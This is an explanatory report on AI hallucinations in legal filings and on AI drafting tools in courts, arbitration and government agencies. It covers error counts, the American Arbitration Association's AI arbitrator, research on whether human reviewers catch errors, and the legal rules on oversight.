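The main collection of cases involving hallucinations in legal filings is a public database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began in 2025. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Six weeks earlier, the software company Vaquill (2026) reported that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases then listed were American. Charlotin finds US court records easier to obtain than those of other countries, so these figures don't show that American lawyers are more careless.

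### Filings that relied on invented law

In September 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer from an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that three of his filings contained "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings. A holding is what a court decided, so the finding covers misdescribed cases as well as invented ones.

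A warning does not always make people check. In a Nevada federal case, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation filed a brief that cited non-existent cases. Their corrected version cited more of them, according to Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt.

In England, too, an experienced barrister relied on a ruling that an AI system had invented and attributed to a senior judge. The case was a High Court dispute worth about £16 million between two Nigerian oil companies. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, also reports that the judge warned against relying on AI output without verifying it.

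A senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service also cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes the Guardian's understanding that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Requiring lawyers to open every case they cite would have caught this error, but requiring them to disclose their use of AI might not have, since someone who types a query into a search engine may not think of it as using AI.

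### Why the count gives no error rate

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, with an exception for some judicial decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It does not try to cover every false citation or every use of AI. The number of recorded cases is therefore the product of several quantities:

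recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with a hallucination × share that someone notices × share that a court writes about × share that the database finds

The database has 376 cases for the third quarter of 2026, but the share of affected filings it captures is unknown. The total for that quarter would be about 750 if the database captures half of them, and 37,600 if it captures one in a hundred. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of filings that lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, which nobody counts.

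The quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, and then to 117 for the fourth quarter up to late November. Charlotin credits better models and tools, which is plausible. But the last figure covers only part of a quarter, and at the same pace the full quarter would reach about 200. Cases also enter the database late. The database grew by 150 cases between mid-October and 23 November, more than the fourth-quarter count. Some of the additions were therefore probably older cases, and the recent figures are likely to rise.

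Recorded hallucinations could also fall while other errors rise. If a filing misses an exception, the court may reject it as an ordinary weak argument without mentioning AI.

Charlotin does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right about fabricated citations, given how many documents courts receive, but his database can't show that misapplied law is also rare.

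Other trackers use different definitions. Barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases in October 2026. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 affected cases in 2026, but it also counted undisclosed AI use and other problems, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

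The people in these records also differ from typical users of legal AI. Many of the British cases involve people who represent themselves, often in employment tribunals. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that chatbots were the tools most often involved. The records therefore provide little evidence about pipelines with a separate verifier.

### Errors by judges and agencies

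In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with AI. Feiner notes in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that both had to apologise and adopt new policies. That October, Senator Chuck Grassley published letters in which the judges explained what had happened.

After Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit, a lawyer for the company pointed out that the opinion misstated the outcomes of three real cases and attributed quotations to real decisions that did not contain them. A program that only checked whether the cases existed would have missed these errors. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools with an order that named parties who were not in the lawsuit and misquoted the law.

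An intern had used ChatGPT in the first case, and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the second. Both judges wrote that the draft had gone onto the public docket before the usual human review, a step their staff had skipped. Software can prevent this by blocking a filing until a named person has approved the draft, but it cannot ensure that the person reads it.

AI use can cause problems even when no false legal authority is involved. A British police officer investigating a case of grievous bodily harm gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother in the case and asked it for the highest possible sentence and "the most tear-jerking" victim statement it could write. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but dismissed the offender's application to challenge his four-year sentence. A sentencing pipeline would treat such a statement as evidence, and a verifier that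 compared the draft judgment with the case file would find that they matched. Someone would have to compare the statement with the interviews to detect the problem.

Fabricated sources have also appeared in government reports. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report contained non-existent academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic at the University of Sydney noticed the errors after the government published the report.

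Official evaluations that report an error rate are rarer, but the Home Office published one in 2025. It tested a language model that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. The department found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and removed them from the pilot. The summaries saved officials an average of 23 minutes per case. Fewer than half of the users said the tool gave them correct information.

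The 9% figure has a known denominator, which the court databases lack. But it combines two faults, one much more serious than the other. A missing reference takes an official some time to find, while a summary that leaves out an arrest could lead to the applicant losing her claim. The figure also measures errors in the summaries, not in the decisions. Officials could have corrected a bad summary by checking the transcript, or decided wrongly despite a good one.

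### An AI system that drafts the arbitrator's award

The best-documented deployed system that divides a legal judgement into stages belongs to the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private body that administers disputes outside the courts. The association launched it on 3 November 2025 (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). In *MAICON 2025 Highlights*, the association describes it as a multi-agent system that works through the pleadings, issues, evidence and law. The system runs on OpenAI's models and, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), its training drew on more than 1,500 construction cases.

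The product page, American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, and Feiner's article give the steps:

1. Both parties agree to use the system and submit their claims, arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law. The parties confirm the summaries or correct them.
3. It then produces a timeline, a summary of each side's position and a list of the key issues, such as whether there was a valid contract. The parties comment on these.
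4. A human arbitrator reads the summaries and comments, and confirms or edits each issue.
5. The AI analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives feedback.
6. The AI drafts an award with reasons, drawing on AAA handbooks that describe how arbitrators evaluate a case.
7. The arbitrator revises the draft, signs it and issues it.

In steps 2 and 3, the parties themselves act as verifiers, a check that the laboratory pipelines lacked. This is a good defence against a misread file, because each party has an incentive to correct errors that hurt their own case. A contractor, for example, knows which invoices she sent and has every reason to object if the summary leaves one out.

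The parties cannot check the AI's legal reasoning, because they never see its analysis of the issues or its draft award, only the award that the arbitrator issues. If the analysis overlooks an exception in the contract, only the arbitrator can catch the error before the decision becomes final. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) suggests that the process may be more transparent than ordinary AAA arbitration. That is a fair description of how the system handles the facts, but not of how it applies the law.

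The system's efficiency may also weaken the final check. In an ordinary case the arbitrator may have to read hundreds of pages before starting on the issues, while here she starts with organised summaries. Unless she spends some of the time saved checking each summary against the exhibits, she relies on the parties to have caught any mistakes.

By March 2026 the AAA's AI arbitrator had issued no awards, partly because both sides must consent to using it. Simson reports in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (2026) that lawyers were interested but reluctant to go first. No later count of awards or independent evaluation of the system's accuracy seems to be public. According to the AAA's page, it is still limited to two-party construction cases that can be decided on documents alone, although the association had planned to extend it to other disputes during 2026.

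The AAA says early results show cases ending 20–25% sooner and costing at least 35% less. It gave the same figures in February 2026, before the first award, so they came from tests, not completed cases. The time saving also fits poorly with the AAA's estimate, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), that cases will take 30–45 days instead of 60–75. Even the smallest reduction within those ranges, from 60 days to 45, is 25%.

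The AAA told Feiner that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with the AI as with another human arbitrator. This would be encouraging evidence of accuracy if the arbitrators had decided the cases before seeing the AI's analysis; otherwise, some of the agreement could be deference. Similar rates of disagreement can also hide different errors, because two arbitrators mostly differ on close questions, while a model may also get an easy one wrong.

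Bridget McCormack, who was leading the AAA when it launched the system, told Feiner that criminal cases and citizens' cases against the government should always stay in public courts. That would exclude sentencing, asylum and most benefits disputes. Contractors and building owners can also choose this process, while asylum seekers have no comparable choice about who decides their claims.

### Tools inside the courts

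Feiner reports on a review of AI in US courts by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen. Court staff use AI to sort filings and answer routine questions, and judges' offices use it to search exhibits or build timelines. Some judges and their staff also ask a model for legal analysis or the likely outcome of a case. Many of these uses go unnoticed, so there is no public record of how often the answers are wrong. Companies see courts as a market. McCormack has since left the AAA to run the judiciary business of Clio, a legal AI company, according to Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*.

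Courts in China and Brazil have put drafting tools into regular use. In 2024, the Intermediate People's Court in Shenzhen introduced a system based on a language model that helps judges from case filing to the draft judgment. In a 2022 opinion, China's Supreme People's Court had already ruled out decisions by AI and left responsibility for the judgment with the judge. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court launched MARIA in December 2024 to draft case reports and summaries of decisions. A 2025 resolution of Brazil's National Council of Justice requires human supervision of such tools.

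German courts have concentrated on mass claims. At the local court in Frankfurt, a system called Frauke extracts flight details from passengers' compensation claims and suggests standard passages for the judgment. In Stuttgart, a system called OLGA sorts appeals over diesel emissions for judges. Both were built for disputes in which thousands of people bring nearly the same case, whereas asylum claims are rarely that similar. Both also leave the judge to choose the text. If Frauke extracts a delay of two hours instead of four, the judge can easily check it against the claim form.

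Most public accounts of these tools come from the courts that commissioned them or the companies that built them, and they focus on time saved. Faster courts can help people who have waited two years for a hearing, but speed is not evidence that the judgments are right. It would be more useful to report how often judges corrected the drafts and how often appeal courts later found errors that the judges had missed.

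### Do people catch the errors?

All these systems depend on someone noticing when the draft is wrong. Few experiments have tested whether practising lawyers or judges notice errors in a language model's legal work, so some of the evidence has to come from studies of other professionals and older tools.

The clearest warning comes from a study of management consultants, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave them a business problem on which GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion, although the accompanying interview notes contained the information needed to correct it. Using GPT-4 made the consultants less likely to solve the problem. Of those without AI, 84.5% were right, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received advice on using it. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a better model's remaining errors may be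 harder to spot.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), by Schwarcz and colleagues, is closer to legal practice. The researchers randomly assigned law students to complete six tasks using OpenAI's o1-preview, a legal research product with retrieval called Vincent AI, or no AI. Both tools improved productivity on most tasks. Work done with o1-preview contained more hallucinations, while work done with Vincent AI contained about as many as work done without AI. The students could have checked the citations from o1-preview but let some false ones through. In this trial, human review did not eliminate the difference in errors between the two tools.

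Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received the same prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. This is evidence against greater trust in algorithms than in experts, but it does not rule out that participants followed both too readily. The civil servants may also have been unusually wary, because they took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud.

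Researchers led by Kosuke Imai tested an older kind of tool in real court hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. They randomly decided whether the judge at a defendant's first hearing would receive a computed risk score and a bail recommendation. This information did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions on cash bail. The score came from a simple formula, without a written argument that could persuade the judge. In contrast, the persuasive prose of AI-written rulings at first misled the Polish examiners who marked them.

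A court or agency cannot settle the matter by counting how often its reviewers change a draft. If e is the share of drafts that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct drafts that the reviewer wrongly changes, then

share of drafts changed = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Suppose an arbitrator changes 3% of an AI's drafts and never makes a correct one wrong. The institution can't tell from that rate how many signed decisions are wrong. The AI could be wrong 3% of the time, with the arbitrator catching every error, so that every signed decision is right. It could also be wrong 10% of the time, with the arbitrator catching three errors in ten, which leaves 7% of signed decisions wrong.

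It could tell the two apart by planting known errors in training files, as the Princeton researchers did with citations in appellate briefs, and measuring how many its reviewers find. The planted errors should include omissions as well as invented cases. Alternatively, a second arbitrator could decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's work. Both methods take reviewers' time, but far less than a full second review of every case.

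### What the law requires

The duty to check a filing falls mostly on whoever signs it. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has long treated a signature as a statement that the signer made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Newer rules are more specific. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one state's court rules under which filings must include a verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The requirement to cite accurately matters more as models invent fewer cases.

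The AI guidance for judges in England and Wales, revised in October 2025, makes them personally responsible for material that appears in their name. Since late 2025, California's rule 10.430 has required any state court that allows generative AI to have a policy that makes users take reasonable steps to verify the output. The rule covers court staff in all their work, but judges only outside their adjudicative role. California's standard for judges' use of AI in deciding cases is only advisory.

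Arbitration has weaker safeguards after the decision. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set aside an award if the arbitrator exceeded his powers, committed misconduct or showed bias, but it generally can't re-examine his reasoning. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, told Bloomberg that he doubted a hallucinated citation would be enough to set aside an award. In the first test case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the claimant alleged that an arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the dispute. A federal court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025, without resolving the question.

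A Canadian court has set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* calls the decision apparently novel and asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious hallucination. The AAA's system could help if it records each edit, since a party could then show that the arbitrator had changed nothing. In January 2026, California's senate voted for a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. A ban on delegation would still leave open whether an arbitrator who signs a draft without reading it has delegated the decision.

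The EU AI Act's high-risk category for courts also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, so a system like the AAA's could fall under the Act if an arbitral body used it in Europe. *Recital 61*, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the risks of bias, error and opacity as reasons for the category and states that AI may support a judge's decision but not replace it.

Some tools on the high-risk list can be exempt from the obligations, for instance if they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The European Commission considers a system that drafts small-claims decisions from structured data and templates to be high-risk, with no exception available, because the draft is so close to the decision. The line is harder to draw for other tools, such as those used in the AAA's stages. A timeline looks preparatory, but a list of the issues already determines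 which legal questions the decision-maker will consider.

Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard or override it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. An authority could therefore train its officials and let them override the system without knowing whether they do so when they should.

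Article 86 also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. An authority can explain that a model summarised the interview and an official made the decision. But if the model also wrote the reasons, the authority can't be sure that they reflect what produced the model's answer.

None of these duties yet applies to AI in courts, asylum or benefits. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Cooley, 2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

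Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts some of these uses. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, if officials at a benefits office routinely sign whatever its system recommends, the office may still be making automated decisions.
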